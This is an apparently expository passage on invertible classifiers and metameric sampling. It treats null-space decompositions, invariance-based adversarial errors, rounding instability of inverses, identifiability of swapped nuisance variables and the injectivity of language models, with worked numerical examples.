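The researchers dropped the linear map to make the discarded part manageable, but they could instead have removed only the ReLU and kept a linear readout, l = Wz + b, where the matrix W has one row for each class. Linear algebra then identifies what the readout ignores. *Task-Relevant Null-Space Residuals for Non-Injective Neural Mappings* (2026) gives the general result that two inputs to a linear map have the same output exactly when their difference lies in the map's null space, the set of vectors it sends to zero.

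The directions at right angles to the null space form the row space, which contains every weighted sum of W's rows. We can split any representation into one part from each:

z = z_row + z_null, with z_row = W⁺Wz,

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, a matrix that undoes W as far as possible. The logits depend only on z_row. The ignored part needn't be useless, however. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) applies this split to networks that learned without labels, and finds that z_null alone still supports classification well above chance.

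Suppose a readout has a single score, with the 1 × 3 matrix W = (1, 2, 2) and b = 0. The representation z = (5, 0, 2) has the score 5 + 0 + 4 = 9. To find its row-space part, we divide the score by 1² + 2² + 2² = 9 and multiply W by the result, which gives z_row = (1, 2, 2). The rest is z_null = (4, −2, 0), which has the score 4 − 4 + 0 = 0. We can therefore add any multiple of (4, −2, 0) to z without changing the score, and the same is true of (2, 0, −1), which points in a different direction. These two vectors span the null space, which is a plane, so the representations with a score of 9 form the parallel plane z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ = 9.

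With a simplified readout, the score would be the first coordinate, and the representations with a score of 9 would again form a plane, z₁ = 9, but with a different tilt. In matrix form, this readout is the special case W = (1, 0, 0), and its null space consists of the vectors whose first coordinate is zero.

We can even turn the linear readout into a simplified one. Add one more step to the end of the invertible network, which replaces z with

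v₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃
v₂ = (2z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃) / 3
v₃ = (2z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃) / 3

This turns (5, 0, 2) into (9, 2, 4). The step has an inverse, so the longer network is still invertible. The first coordinate of its output is now the score, and v₂ and v₃ give the representation's position on the plane. The same construction works for 1,000 classes whenever the rows of W are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The representations with the same logits then form a flat set of 149,528 dimensions with either readout. So a network with the simplified readout can compute anything it could compute with such a linear readout, as long as its invertible layers can include this extra step.

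Mackowiak and colleagues' readout is also linear. It compares z with a learned centre μ_y for each class y and gives the highest probability to the class with the nearest centre. The squared distance is ‖z‖² − 2μ_y·z + ‖μ_y‖². The ‖z‖² term is the same for every class, so it cancels when classes are compared, leaving an expression that is linear in z. With 1,000 centres, the class probabilities depend on at most 999 directions of the representation.

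In an ordinary network, the null space of the readout is much less informative and may contain only the zero vector. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives the example of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that computes 1,000 logits from 768 final features. Its readout can preserve all 768, in which case any information missing from the logits was lost in earlier layers. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions, but a change within it need not correspond to any image, as it always would in a bijective network.

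The coordinate version mainly saves work. To combine one image's logits with another image's discarded part (metameric sampling), we copy two lists of numbers and run the network backwards. With a general W, we would first have to compute the projections. The difference matters more during training, because W and its null space change at every step, while z_n stays in the same coordinates. We can therefore easily train a second model on z_n alone, or add a penalty on what z_n contains.

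Having fixed coordinates doesn't make the split unique, though. Suppose a second image has the representation (−2, 1, 0), which the extra step turns into (0, −1, −2). If we keep the first image's score of 9 and take the other two numbers from the second image, we get (9, −1, −2), which corresponds to z = (−1, 3, 2). Now suppose the network had stored v₁ + v₂ in its second coordinate instead of v₂. Every image would have the same score as before, and we could still recover everything, but the same swap would produce z = (−7, 0, 8). Both results have a score of 9 and so lie on the same plane, but they are different points and would give different pictures. The logits alone determine which images the classifier can't tell apart, but which of those images a swap produces also depends on how the network happens to arrange its nuisance variables.

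## Swapping the discarded part between two images

Because the discarded part is in fixed coordinates, we can combine one image's class scores with everything else from another image and look at the result. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* introduced this procedure as metameric sampling. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are lights that look the same but have different mixtures of wavelengths. For a network, a metamer is an input that differs from a reference image but produces the same activations at a chosen layer, in this case the logits.

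Given two images, A and B, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run A forwards through the network and keep its logit variables, z_s.
2. Run B forwards and keep its nuisance variables, z_n.
3. Join the two lists into one complete final representation.
4. Run the network backwards from that representation.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, with no search and no further training.

The two-number coupling layer y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + x₁² gives a small example of the swap. Let y₂ be the only logit and y₁ the ignored variable. The input A = (1, 2) maps to (1, 3), and B = (3, 0) maps to (3, 9). Combining A's logit of 3 with B's ignored value of 3 gives y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 3. Inverting the layer gives x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 3 − 3² = −6. The metamer is therefore (3, −6), and its logit is −6 + 9 = 3, the same as A's.

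The metamer has B's first number, but its second number comes from neither input. Changing x₁ from 1 to 3 would raise the logit by 8, so x₂ has to fall by 8, from 2 to −6, to keep the logit at 3. A swap therefore doesn't paste a piece of one image into another. The logit still depends on x₁, even though it doesn't depend on y₁.

### What the swapped images look like

An MNIST metamer combines the 10 logits of image A with the 774 nuisance variables of image B. Suppose A is a "3" and B is a "7". If the logits held the class and the nuisance variables held only the handwriting style, we would expect the metamer to be a "3" with the slant and stroke width of the "7".

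In the experiments, the metamers looked like the image that supplied z_n. With this pair, a person would see a "7", but all ten logits would be those of the "3". On ImageNet, too, the metamer looked like B but had all 1,000 of A's logits. The classifier's decision, confidence and full ranking of the classes were therefore the same as for A. This worked for almost any image, even though the MNIST network rarely misclassifies ordinary test digits. On an ordinary ResNet, the researchers had to search for such images using gradients and could match the logits only approximately.

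One likely reason is that a classifier stretches the differences between classes. In the earlier example of repeated coupling steps, ten rounds multiplied u by 1,024 and divided v by 1,024. Suppose u is the logit and v the ignored variable, and A's logit differs from B's by 5. Replacing B's logit with A's changes the input by only 5/1,024, or about 0.005, so the metamer is almost identical to B. Real networks aren't linear, but if they strongly stretch the logit directions, running them backwards also shrinks changes in the logits.

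The nuisance variables may also hold most of the layout. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes an experiment with a Real NVP model trained on faces. The researchers replaced the final numbers that corresponded to a 10 by 10 square in the middle of a 32 by 32 image, then ran the network backwards. A new piece of face appeared in the square, and the rest of the picture hardly changed. That network generates images instead of classifying them but, like the classifier, it is made of coupling layers. If the classifier's final numbers also correspond to places in the image, most of the shapes in a metamer will come from B.

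A swap doesn't measure how much information about an image the logits capture, although *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* takes the pictures to mean that they capture only a small fraction. The same detail can be present in both z_s and z_n, so when the two come from different images and disagree, the picture can follow z_n even if z_s holds plenty of detail about A. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recovered colours, textures and backgrounds from the logits of ordinary networks.

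### Errors of invariance and errors of sensitivity

The metamer that looks like a "7" is an invariance-based error, meaning that two images have the same network output but different correct labels. The classifier must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. The same definition works for the activations of any layer, and metameric sampling applies it to the logits.

Research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, has mostly dealt with the reverse case, where the classifier responds to something it should ignore. Someone changes an image too slightly to alter its correct label, but the classifier's decision changes.

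*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) drew the same distinction slightly earlier and explained it with three features. The correct label depends on features 1 and 2, but a classifier has learned to use features 1 and 3, which separate its training examples perfectly. Feature 3 is unnecessary for the correct label, so changing it can alter only the classifier's decision. Feature 2 is missing from what the classifier uses, so the decision stays the same even when a change to that feature alters the correct label.

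A single image can nevertheless be both kinds of error. Suppose we start with a correctly classified "8" and add a faint pattern that makes the classifier call it a "3". The result is a small-perturbation error relative to the original "8". It is also an invariance-based error relative to any correctly classified "3", because the classifier gives both images the same label when their correct labels differ. Tang and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the trick needs a second starting image, whereas their own method has to begin with the "3" and change it. They also argued that missing and unnecessary features are different faults and need different remedies.

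Requiring equal logits makes the overlap smaller, because the altered "8" would have to match all ten scores of a particular "3". Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that if only the decision has to match, any unaltered test image of an "8" that the classifier calls a "3" would count as an error. They therefore also require the change to be small.

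With that limit on size, avoiding one kind of error can cause the other. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, changing every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 could not alter its correct decision. But some changes of that size turn one digit into another. The classifier matched people's labels on 63% of 100 digits altered by an automated method, and on only 12% of 50 digits altered by hand by one of the researchers. The guarantee was valid, but it was based on the assumption that the correct label would stay the same.

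### Moving between spheres unnoticed

Somebody has to judge what a metamer of a digit shows, but when the task is to tell two spheres apart, a point's distance from the centre determines its label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* used spheres with radii of 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions, and its invertible classifier reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then mapped the classifier's decisions on the plane through a data point and one of its metamers, and found a path from the inner sphere to the outer one along which the decision never changed. A second classifier, trained only on the nuisance variables, did not have this fault, so those variables contained information about the label that the first classifier had not used.

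A hand-built classifier that ignores the last coordinate, like the one described earlier, can have perfect accuracy and still have this fault. Suppose it outputs "outer" when the squares of the first 99 coordinates add up to more than 10, and "inner" otherwise. It classifies every inner point correctly and misclassifies fewer than one in 10^50 random outer points. But raising an inner point's last coordinate from 0 to √99 (about 9.95) moves the point to the outer sphere, and the classifier still outputs "inner".

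Training can produce similar faults. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that classify points as lying on an inner sphere of radius 1 or an outer sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network rotates the input, computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates, and classifies the point as "outer" when the sum exceeds 1. It is correct everywhere only if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million examples, the network had 325 weights outside this range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random test points. When a point's length is spread over hundreds of coordinates, the effects of weights that are too high and too low mostly cancel out.

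The network is too sensitive to a coordinate if its weight is above 1, and too insensitive if its weight is below 0.59. With a weight of 0.5, for example, an outer point on that axis gets a sum of 0.5 × 1.69 = 0.845, so the network classifies it as "inner". The hand-built classifier is the extreme case, with a weight of 0.

Tang and colleagues made a network ignore coordinates by giving it too few units. Their spheres had radii of 0.8 and 1 in 100 dimensions, and their network had 90 hidden units, so its output did not depend on ten directions. It still misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 random points. Setting the coordinates in those directions to roughly 0.2 each moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output. They report that small-perturbation errors were hard to find in this network, which supports their view that the two faults have different causes.

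### From the pictures to "too invariant"

The researchers conclude from the swapped digits and photographs that the classifier is too invariant, meaning that it ignores changes that matter to the class. The argument needs four premises:

1. The metamer has the same logits as A.
2. Its correct label is B's class and not A's.
3. It is the kind of image that the classifier ought to get right.
4. The error happens because the classifier ignores something about the class.

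The first premise follows from the construction and needs no assumption about realism.

The second needs only the weak assumption that the metamer is recognisable enough to have a correct label. Tramèr and colleagues build this into their definition by letting the oracle put an image in a "garbage class", which stops it from counting as an invariance-based error. They asked 40 people to act as the oracle for altered digits and counted a success only when at least 70% agreed on a new label. The method that changed each pixel by up to 0.4 succeeded for 37% of its images, while the hand-made versions succeeded for 88%. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) likewise found that an earlier algorithm for generating such images did not determine their labels correctly, and used human labels instead. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*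 shows its metamers as pictures for readers to judge. That's good enough for a clear "7", but it doesn't measure how many metamers people would label with B's class.

The third premise depends entirely on which images count as realistic. A classifier without a garbage class has to give some scores to every input, including meaningless speckle, and nobody would call it too invariant because some speckle gets the same scores as a fire engine. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how varied such inputs are using the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variation in a set of images. (It is 2 for two directions with equal variance, but only about 1.2 if one has nine times the variance of the other.) The images that an ImageNet ResNet-50 confidently assigns to a class spread over more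 than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread over about 20. The researchers found these images by searching from random noise, so the wide spread is unsurprising. Still, the network confidently put them in a class, and photographs vary little in almost all of the directions in which these images vary.

So finding another image with the same scores means little in itself. Metamers are better evidence than speckle because people can recognise what they show. Whether they are enough depends on what we expect of a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues want it to agree with the oracle on every input the oracle can label, however rare. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) study what a network ignores by recovering only images that are likely under the training data, which excludes adversarial examples. By this narrower standard, a metamer that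 looks like a "7" to us might not count.

The fourth premise raises a different problem. Compared with A, the metamer is an invariance-based error. But it looks like B, and compared with B it has the same correct label and a different output, as in a small-perturbation error. Perhaps the classifier does respond to the shape of the "7", and a faint pattern elsewhere in the image cancels that response, as x₂ = −6 cancelled the effect of x₁ = 3. It would then be misleading to say that the classifier ignores the shape. The hand-built sphere classifier does ignore a coordinate of its input, but we can't tell from a picture of a metamer which of these faults a trained network has. It would be better evidence if a probe trained on z_n could predict the class of unaltered real images, a test that needs no assumption about realism.

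### When metamers follow the data

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* gives a condition under which the third premise would hold in a strict sense. Metamers follow the same distribution as the data if z_s and z_n are statistically independent, that is, if

p(z_s, z_n) = p(z_s) p(z_n).

If an image's logits and nuisance variables are independent, knowing the logits doesn't help predict the nuisance variables. Pairing the logits of one random image with the nuisance variables of another then gives the same distribution of pairs as taking both from a single image.

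Suppose z_s and z_n can each be only 0 or 1. If all four combinations are equally common among real images, swapping produces the same four combinations equally often. If only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, swapping between them gives (0, 1) or (1, 0), which no real image has. The network will still run backwards from (0, 1) and produce an input, but we can't learn from the data what that input should look like.

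Nothing in ordinary training makes the two parts independent, and the swaps suggest that they are far from it. If they were independent on MNIST, metamers made from random pairs would be distributed exactly like test digits, and the classifier would get only about 0.39% of them wrong. But the classifier always gives a metamer the same label it gives A. A and B are different digits in about nine random pairs out of ten, so if metamers usually look like B, the classifier gets around 90% of them wrong, which contradicts independence. The more reliably people see B's class in a metamer, the further an accurate classifier's two parts must be from independence.

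On real digits, the logits indicate the class, so if the nuisance variables do too, the two parts must be related. A metamer with the logits of a "3" and the nuisance variables of a "7" then combines values that don't normally occur together in real images. Rombach and colleagues avoid this problem by training an additional network designed to make the discarded part independent of the representation.

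Metamers that fail the condition can still be relevant, because a dataset can leave out images that are common elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues show this with a toy model. One feature defines the correct label, and a second is almost unrelated to it, agreeing with the label 50.5% of the time. Whoever collects the dataset removes unusual examples, and in the rest, the second feature agrees with the label about 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature is then about 95% accurate on the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels may be such a feature in MNIST, where it predicts an "8" fairly well.

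Swapping the ignored feature between two examples with different labels usually produces an example whose two features disagree. Such examples make up only about 5% of the dataset but almost half of all cases outside it. A swap that looks unnatural compared with the dataset can therefore reveal a fault that would matter in use. It can also produce an image that would never occur anywhere, and we can't tell from an ImageNet metamer alone which has happened.

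The method of choosing the image also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared two search methods for finding images that leave a ResNet-50's response nearly unchanged. For a late layer of the standard network, other networks recognised the images from one method far more accurately than those from the other. Metameric sampling also selects a particular image, the one with B's nuisance variables, and rearranging those variables would give a different image. A single metamer that is a clear "7" with the logits of a "3" shows that the classifier gives those logits to at least one clear "7", however the image was found. How often swaps produce such images depends on the arrangement of the nuisance variables as well as on the classifier.

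Using pairs of existing photographs avoids the question of whether generated images are realistic. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and another large collection for photographs that look starkly different but that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, represents almost identically. It found pairs whose CLIP representations had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. To ensure that the pictures differed visually, it also required a similarity below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. These pairs match only approximately, and in CLIP's representation rather than in class scores.

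## What exact inversion guarantees and what it does not

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* presents the fully invertible RevNet as a way to "exactly visualize" changes to the final representation. In exact arithmetic it does this, because each final representation belongs to one input, which the inverse recovers. But computers round numbers, and most classifiers aren't invertible at all. A metamer can also mislead even when the inversion is exact, because B's nuisance variables may mean something different when combined with A's logits.

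### Rounding errors and exploding inverses

Jacobsen and colleagues tested i-RevNet's inverse by running images forwards and backwards through the network and comparing the results with the originals. The average relative error was about 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the ImageNet validation images and 5 × 10⁻⁶ on 10,000 images of random noise. An image of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, treated as a vector, has a length of at most 388. A relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is therefore at most 0.0012 in total, or 0.3 of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even if the whole error fell on a single value, rounding to the nearest step would restore the original.

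These round trips start from an image, whereas a swap starts from an edited representation. Edits of the same size can have large or small effects on the resulting image, depending on their direction. Jacobsen and colleagues also computed the network's local derivative at an image, a matrix that describes how small changes to the pixels change the representation. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches 150,528 perpendicular directions. In a typical case, the largest 1,000 make up 80% of the sum of their squares and the largest 10,000 make up 97%, leaving 3% for the other 140,528.

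By these figures, the network stretches a typical direction among the top 1,000 about 60 times as much as a typical direction among the bottom 140,528. The inverse does the opposite, so a small edit in a weakly stretched direction changes the image about 60 times as much as an equal edit in a strongly stretched one. Rounding disturbs each number by less than one part in ten million, so reconstruction errors stay small even after magnification, but swaps make much larger changes than rounding does.

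Rounding can prevent an invertible network from recovering its input. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a coupling layer that multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Each such layer shrinks the difference between two inputs tenfold. After eight layers, the inputs 1 and 2 differ by only 0.00000001, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size. The computer may store both as the same number, and then no inverse can tell them apart. The inverse also multiplies any rounding error by ten at every layer, so an error of half that gap grows to about 0.7 after eight layers.

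This can't happen in a single additive layer, which doesn't multiply. Behrmann and colleagues prove that the inverse of an additive layer can magnify errors only up to a fixed limit if the function it adds has a limited slope. For affine layers, no limit holds for all inputs. Errors can still grow large in a network of additive layers, because the limits multiply from layer to layer. In the earlier example of repeated additive steps, ten rounds shrank one coordinate by a factor of 1,024, so the inverse magnifies errors in it by the same factor.

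Inversion is especially likely to fail on inputs unlike the training data. Behrmann and colleagues took a version of the image generator Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and ran 10,000 images from each of several other datasets through it and back. The reconstruction error was low for CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, but it was infinite for 25% of photographs of places, 37% of textures, 39% of images from a reduced version of ImageNet, and every image of random noise. Residual Flow, a generator whose layers have limited slopes, had no infinite errors, but it was less precise on CIFAR-10, with an average error of 0.029 compared with Glow's 0.00006.

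Training a classifier with cross-entropy does not prevent the problem, because the loss does not depend on the inverse. Behrmann and colleagues tried adding two penalties. The finite-difference penalty compares the outputs for an input and a slightly altered copy, penalizes large differences, and does the same for the inverse. The likelihood penalty trains the network partly as an image generator. It rewards a larger sum of the logarithms of the singular values, and because a logarithm falls steeply near zero, it strongly discourages very small singular values.

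| Coupling | Penalty | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Reconstruction error | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | none | 89.73% | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Additive | finite-difference | 89.71% | 0.0011 | 0.087 |
| Additive | likelihood | 89.52% | 0.00099 | 0.039 |
| Affine | none | 89.07% | infinite | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Affine | finite-difference | 89.47% | 0.00096 | 0.096 |
| Affine | likelihood | 89.71% | 0.0013 | 0.035 |

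Both penalties fixed the affine classifier without reducing accuracy, and training with the finite-difference penalty took only 1.26 times as long. But the penalties work only near the training images. Behrmann and colleagues recommend designs such as Residual Flow for stability everywhere. Keeping the affine multiplier between 0.5 and 1 also helps, but doesn't guarantee stability everywhere. Gomez and colleagues pointed out that additive layers can avoid rounding errors altogether if all numbers are stored as whole multiples of a fixed small unit. The backward pass then subtracts exactly what the forward pass added, however unstable the network is.

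i-RevNet's small errors therefore don't settle how accurate the metamers are. i-RevNet uses only additive coupling, while the last stage of the fully invertible RevNet for ImageNet is affine. Its metamers are mostly recognisable, so the inverse can't have failed completely. A simple check is to run a metamer forwards again and compare its logits with A's. If they match, the picture really does have those logits, however inaccurate the inverse was. It may still not be the picture that belongs to B's nuisance variables. In the eight-layer example, 1 and 2 can produce the same stored number, so both would pass the check.

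The inverse can also return pixel values outside the range 0 to 1. Saving the picture as an image file clips those values and rounds the rest, so the saved picture is a slightly different input and may have different logits. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* mentions that coloured artefacts sometimes appear in its ImageNet metamers, and out-of-range values are one possible cause. To be sure that the picture people see has A's logits, one would have to run the saved file through the network.

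### "The same nuisance" in two different images

Even with perfect arithmetic, a swap relies on B's nuisance variables having the same meaning with A's logits as with B's. Training doesn't ensure this, and rearranging the nuisance variables changes the result, as the linear-readout example showed. The effect can be large. In the earlier two-number example, A = (1, 2) had a logit of 3 and an ignored value of 1, while B = (3, 0) had a logit of 9 and an ignored value of 3. Combining A's logit with B's ignored value produced (3, −6).

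We can add one more coupling layer at the end that replaces z_n with z_n + z_s. Every input keeps its logit, so the classifier and all its pre-images stay the same. But A's ignored value is now 1 + 3 = 4, and B's is 3 + 9 = 12. If we combine A's logit of 3 with B's ignored value of 12 and run the network backwards, inverting the new layer gives 12 − 3 = 9. So x₁ = 9 and x₂ = 3 − 9² = −78, and the metamer is (9, −78).

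Other versions of the extra layer give other metamers. If the layer subtracts a third of the logit from the ignored value, that value becomes 0 for both A and B, and the swap returns A. Replacing z_n with z_n + c·z_s gives x₁ = 3 + 6c, so by choosing c we can reach any point in A's pre-image, which is the curve x₂ = 3 − x₁². The classifier determines this curve but not which point on it has "B's nuisance".

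A change to z_n can alter the result of the swap only if the change depends on the logit. For example, if the network stored 2z_n instead, the inverse would halve it whatever the logit was, and the swap would still give (3, −6).

Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, prove a similar result about causal models. A counterfactual question asks how a particular case would have turned out if one variable had been different and the hidden circumstances had stayed the same. Their result covers models that compute their variables in a fixed order, with one hidden variable for each, and that are invertible at every step. Two such models that fit the same data give the same answers to all counterfactual questions if the translation between their hidden variables is the same in every context, but they can disagree if it varies.

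In their smallest example, X and a hidden variable U are independent and follow the standard bell curve. One model sets Y = U. The other sets Y = U when X is positive and Y = −U when X is negative. Because the bell curve is symmetric, both models produce the same distribution of X and Y. But if we observe X = 1 and Y = 2 and ask what Y would have been with X = −1, the first model gives 2 and the second gives −2. We can't tell which is right from any number of samples of X and Y.

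If X is the logit and U the nuisance variable, these are two invertible classifiers with the same logits. In both, z_s and z_n are independent, so metamers follow the distribution of the data. But independence doesn't make a swap unique, because a given pair of images can still have two equally realistic metamers that look different.

This problem has a long history in nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent hidden sources from observations that mix them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain it in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* with a construction that Darmois published in 1952. A children's growth chart uses the same idea. It converts a child's height into a percentile among children of the same age, and this percentile is independent of age. We could equally convert age into a percentile among children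 of the same height, which would be independent of height. Either percentile, together with the measurement it is independent of, describes the child completely, so we can't tell from independence alone which pair contains the true sources.

Training a classifier determines z_s, but z_n can be rearranged in many ways if it has more than one coordinate, and on ImageNet it has 149,528. For example, if two nuisance variables follow independent standard bell curves, we can rotate them by an angle that depends on the logit. They remain independent of the logit and of each other, but swaps now give different images. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a broad family of rearrangements that leave a distribution unchanged. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives a general method for building models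 that fit the data equally well but give different counterfactual predictions whenever the hidden variables have several dimensions.

Extra information can remove much of the ambiguity. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs of this that use the order of observations in time, a known variable that affects the sources' distribution, or limits on how the sources can mix. Ordinary classifier training imposes no such condition on z_n, because cross-entropy depends only on the logits.

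The freedom to choose coordinates is also a problem in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers use an invertible map to convert the network's activations into new coordinates, replace some of them with values from another input, convert back, and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as it would after the corresponding swap in the algorithm, they count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. This resembles metameric sampling, except that the researchers train the map to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

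Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, for essentially any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some invertible map aligns the two. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hidden layers lose no information about the input. In their experiments, the task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Using RevNets as the maps, they aligned an algorithm for this task almost perfectly with language models whose weights were still random, and which therefore couldn't do the task.

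Agreement was low when the test sentences used names absent from training, so Sutter and colleagues suggest that such tests should include generalisation. Agreement under linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers dispute whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive. Requiring linear maps wouldn't make swaps unique anyway, since adding z_s to z_n is linear.

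Nobody trains a classifier's nuisance variables to make its metamers look a certain way, so metamers are less open to this kind of overfitting. Still, we have no reason to think the arrangement a network happens to learn is the right one. A metamer is good evidence that the classifier gives these logits to this picture, but poor evidence that z_n stores a particular feature, such as the slant of a digit.

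### What inversion adds to the raw image

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* relies on the fact that a bijective network F preserves all information about the label, so that I(y;x) = I(y;F(x)). The raw image already contains all of this information, so an invertible network adds nothing to the amount available.

The invertible network lets us move around inside a pre-image. With an ordinary classifier, we can test whether a given change to the pixels preserves the logits, but we have to search for changes that do. With the invertible network, any change to z_n alone preserves the logits, and the inverse computes the corresponding changes to the pixels. This saves a lot of searching when an image has 150,528 pixel values and the classifier has 1,000 logits.

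In a bijective network, every combination of z_s and z_n corresponds to an input. This isn't true if we simply keep a copy of the image next to the logits. If we join image A's logits to a copy of image B, no input produces that pair unless B already has those logits.

The split into two parts also allows some bookkeeping that the raw image doesn't:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s)

The last term is the information that z_n adds about the label beyond what the logits provide. In the lopsided collection from earlier, nine in ten circles are red and nine in ten squares are blue. Suppose a classifier names the shape from colour alone. The full picture determines the shape, so I(y;x) = 1 bit. Colour provides 0.53 bits, and z_n, which the classifier ignores, adds the remaining 0.47.

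That 0.47 doesn't depend on how the network arranges its nuisance variable, but I(y;z_n) does. The variable might record the shape, in which case it has 1 bit of information about the label. Or it might record whether the colour is the usual one for the shape, which together with the colour also identifies the picture. On its own, this gives no information about the label, because nine in ten circles and nine in ten squares have their usual colour. The arrangement also affects swaps. If we combine the colour of a red circle with the nuisance variable of a blue square, we get a red square in the first case and the same red circle in the second.

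### From an invertible network to ordinary ones

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* argues that findings about invertible classifiers also apply to ordinary ones, because the two have similar building blocks and behave alike. In training, the cross-entropy of the bijective i-RevNet and a ResNet fell at almost the same rate, and both networks separated the classes gradually from layer to layer. The researchers also searched for the same kind of error in an ordinary ResNet and found it.

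They add that ResNets themselves are provably bijective under mild conditions. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because networks trained in the usual way may not meet these conditions, and the inversion procedure described earlier failed on some of those networks.

Perhaps the best reason to expect the same fault is that researchers usually train both kinds of network with the same penalty, cross-entropy. If a network can classify every training image confidently by colour alone, using shape as well would barely reduce the penalty, whether or not the network's layers are invertible.

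Some properties of the invertible classifier come from its design. If pixel values have no limits, the images with a given list of logits form a single connected piece, because the continuous inverse produces them from a flat space of 149,528 dimensions. We can therefore move continuously from A to any of its metamers without changing the logits, whatever the network has learned. In an ordinary network, max pooling can split the pre-image into many separate pieces, so such a path may not exist. The design doesn't determine whether the images along the path look like anything recognizable, so we can learn about training only from their appearance.

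An invertible network loses information only in the readout, while an ordinary one can lose it in any layer. In the experiment that changed a "3" into a "6", the first layer had already removed the difference. So an invertible classifier can show that standard training allows a certain fault at a certain accuracy, but it can't show where an ordinary network loses information or which information it loses.

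Ordinary networks may be nearly invertible too. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard language model almost certainly gives every prompt a different final state, even though many of its layers are not one-to-one. The squared distance between the final states of two prompts is such a smooth function of the network's weights that it is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights that random initialisation has no chance of hitting. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the distance can't be zero for all weights. The argument covers every pair of prompts up to a given length because there are finitely many of them. They also show that the result still holds after a finite amount of training. When they compared about five billion pairs of prompts on six models, they found no two prompts with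 the same final state.

The proof depends on prompts being discrete. By analogy, two pixels x₁ and x₂ with whole-number values from 0 to 255 can be combined into the single number x₁ + x₂/1000. The pixels (7, 42) give 7.042, from which we can read both values, so the map is one-to-one. If pixels can have fractional values, (7.042, 0) gives the same result and the map is no longer one-to-one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws the same distinction between strict invertibility and invertibility on a restricted set of inputs, and calls a model invertible if one can find an inverse in practice.

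Finding that inverse can be hard even when the map is one-to-one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of ten tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid searching them all by using the hidden states at every position. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so they can recover the prompt one token at a time, in at most 10 × 32,000 = 320,000 trials. Their method recovered every token of 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. The theorem implies that the prompt can in principle be recovered from the final state alone, but how to do this efficiently remains an open problem.

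Noise also limits the method, which is guaranteed to work only if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In the pixel analogy, the closest results are 0.001 apart, so an error of more than 0.0005 can give the wrong x₂.

Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. Stored pixels are whole numbers, so a similar theorem may hold for some image classifiers in exact arithmetic. In practice, it couldn't hold for the logits, because there are far more possible images than possible lists of logits. The proof also doesn't cover ReLU networks, because it requires smooth activation functions.

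Even a fast and exact way to recover prompts wouldn't make swaps possible. Prompts correspond to isolated points in a continuous space of hidden states, so combining parts of two prompts' states generally gives a state that no prompt produces. Metameric sampling needs a network that is one-to-one and has an input for every representation.

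## Reading labels from the ignored variables, compared with probing ordinary networks

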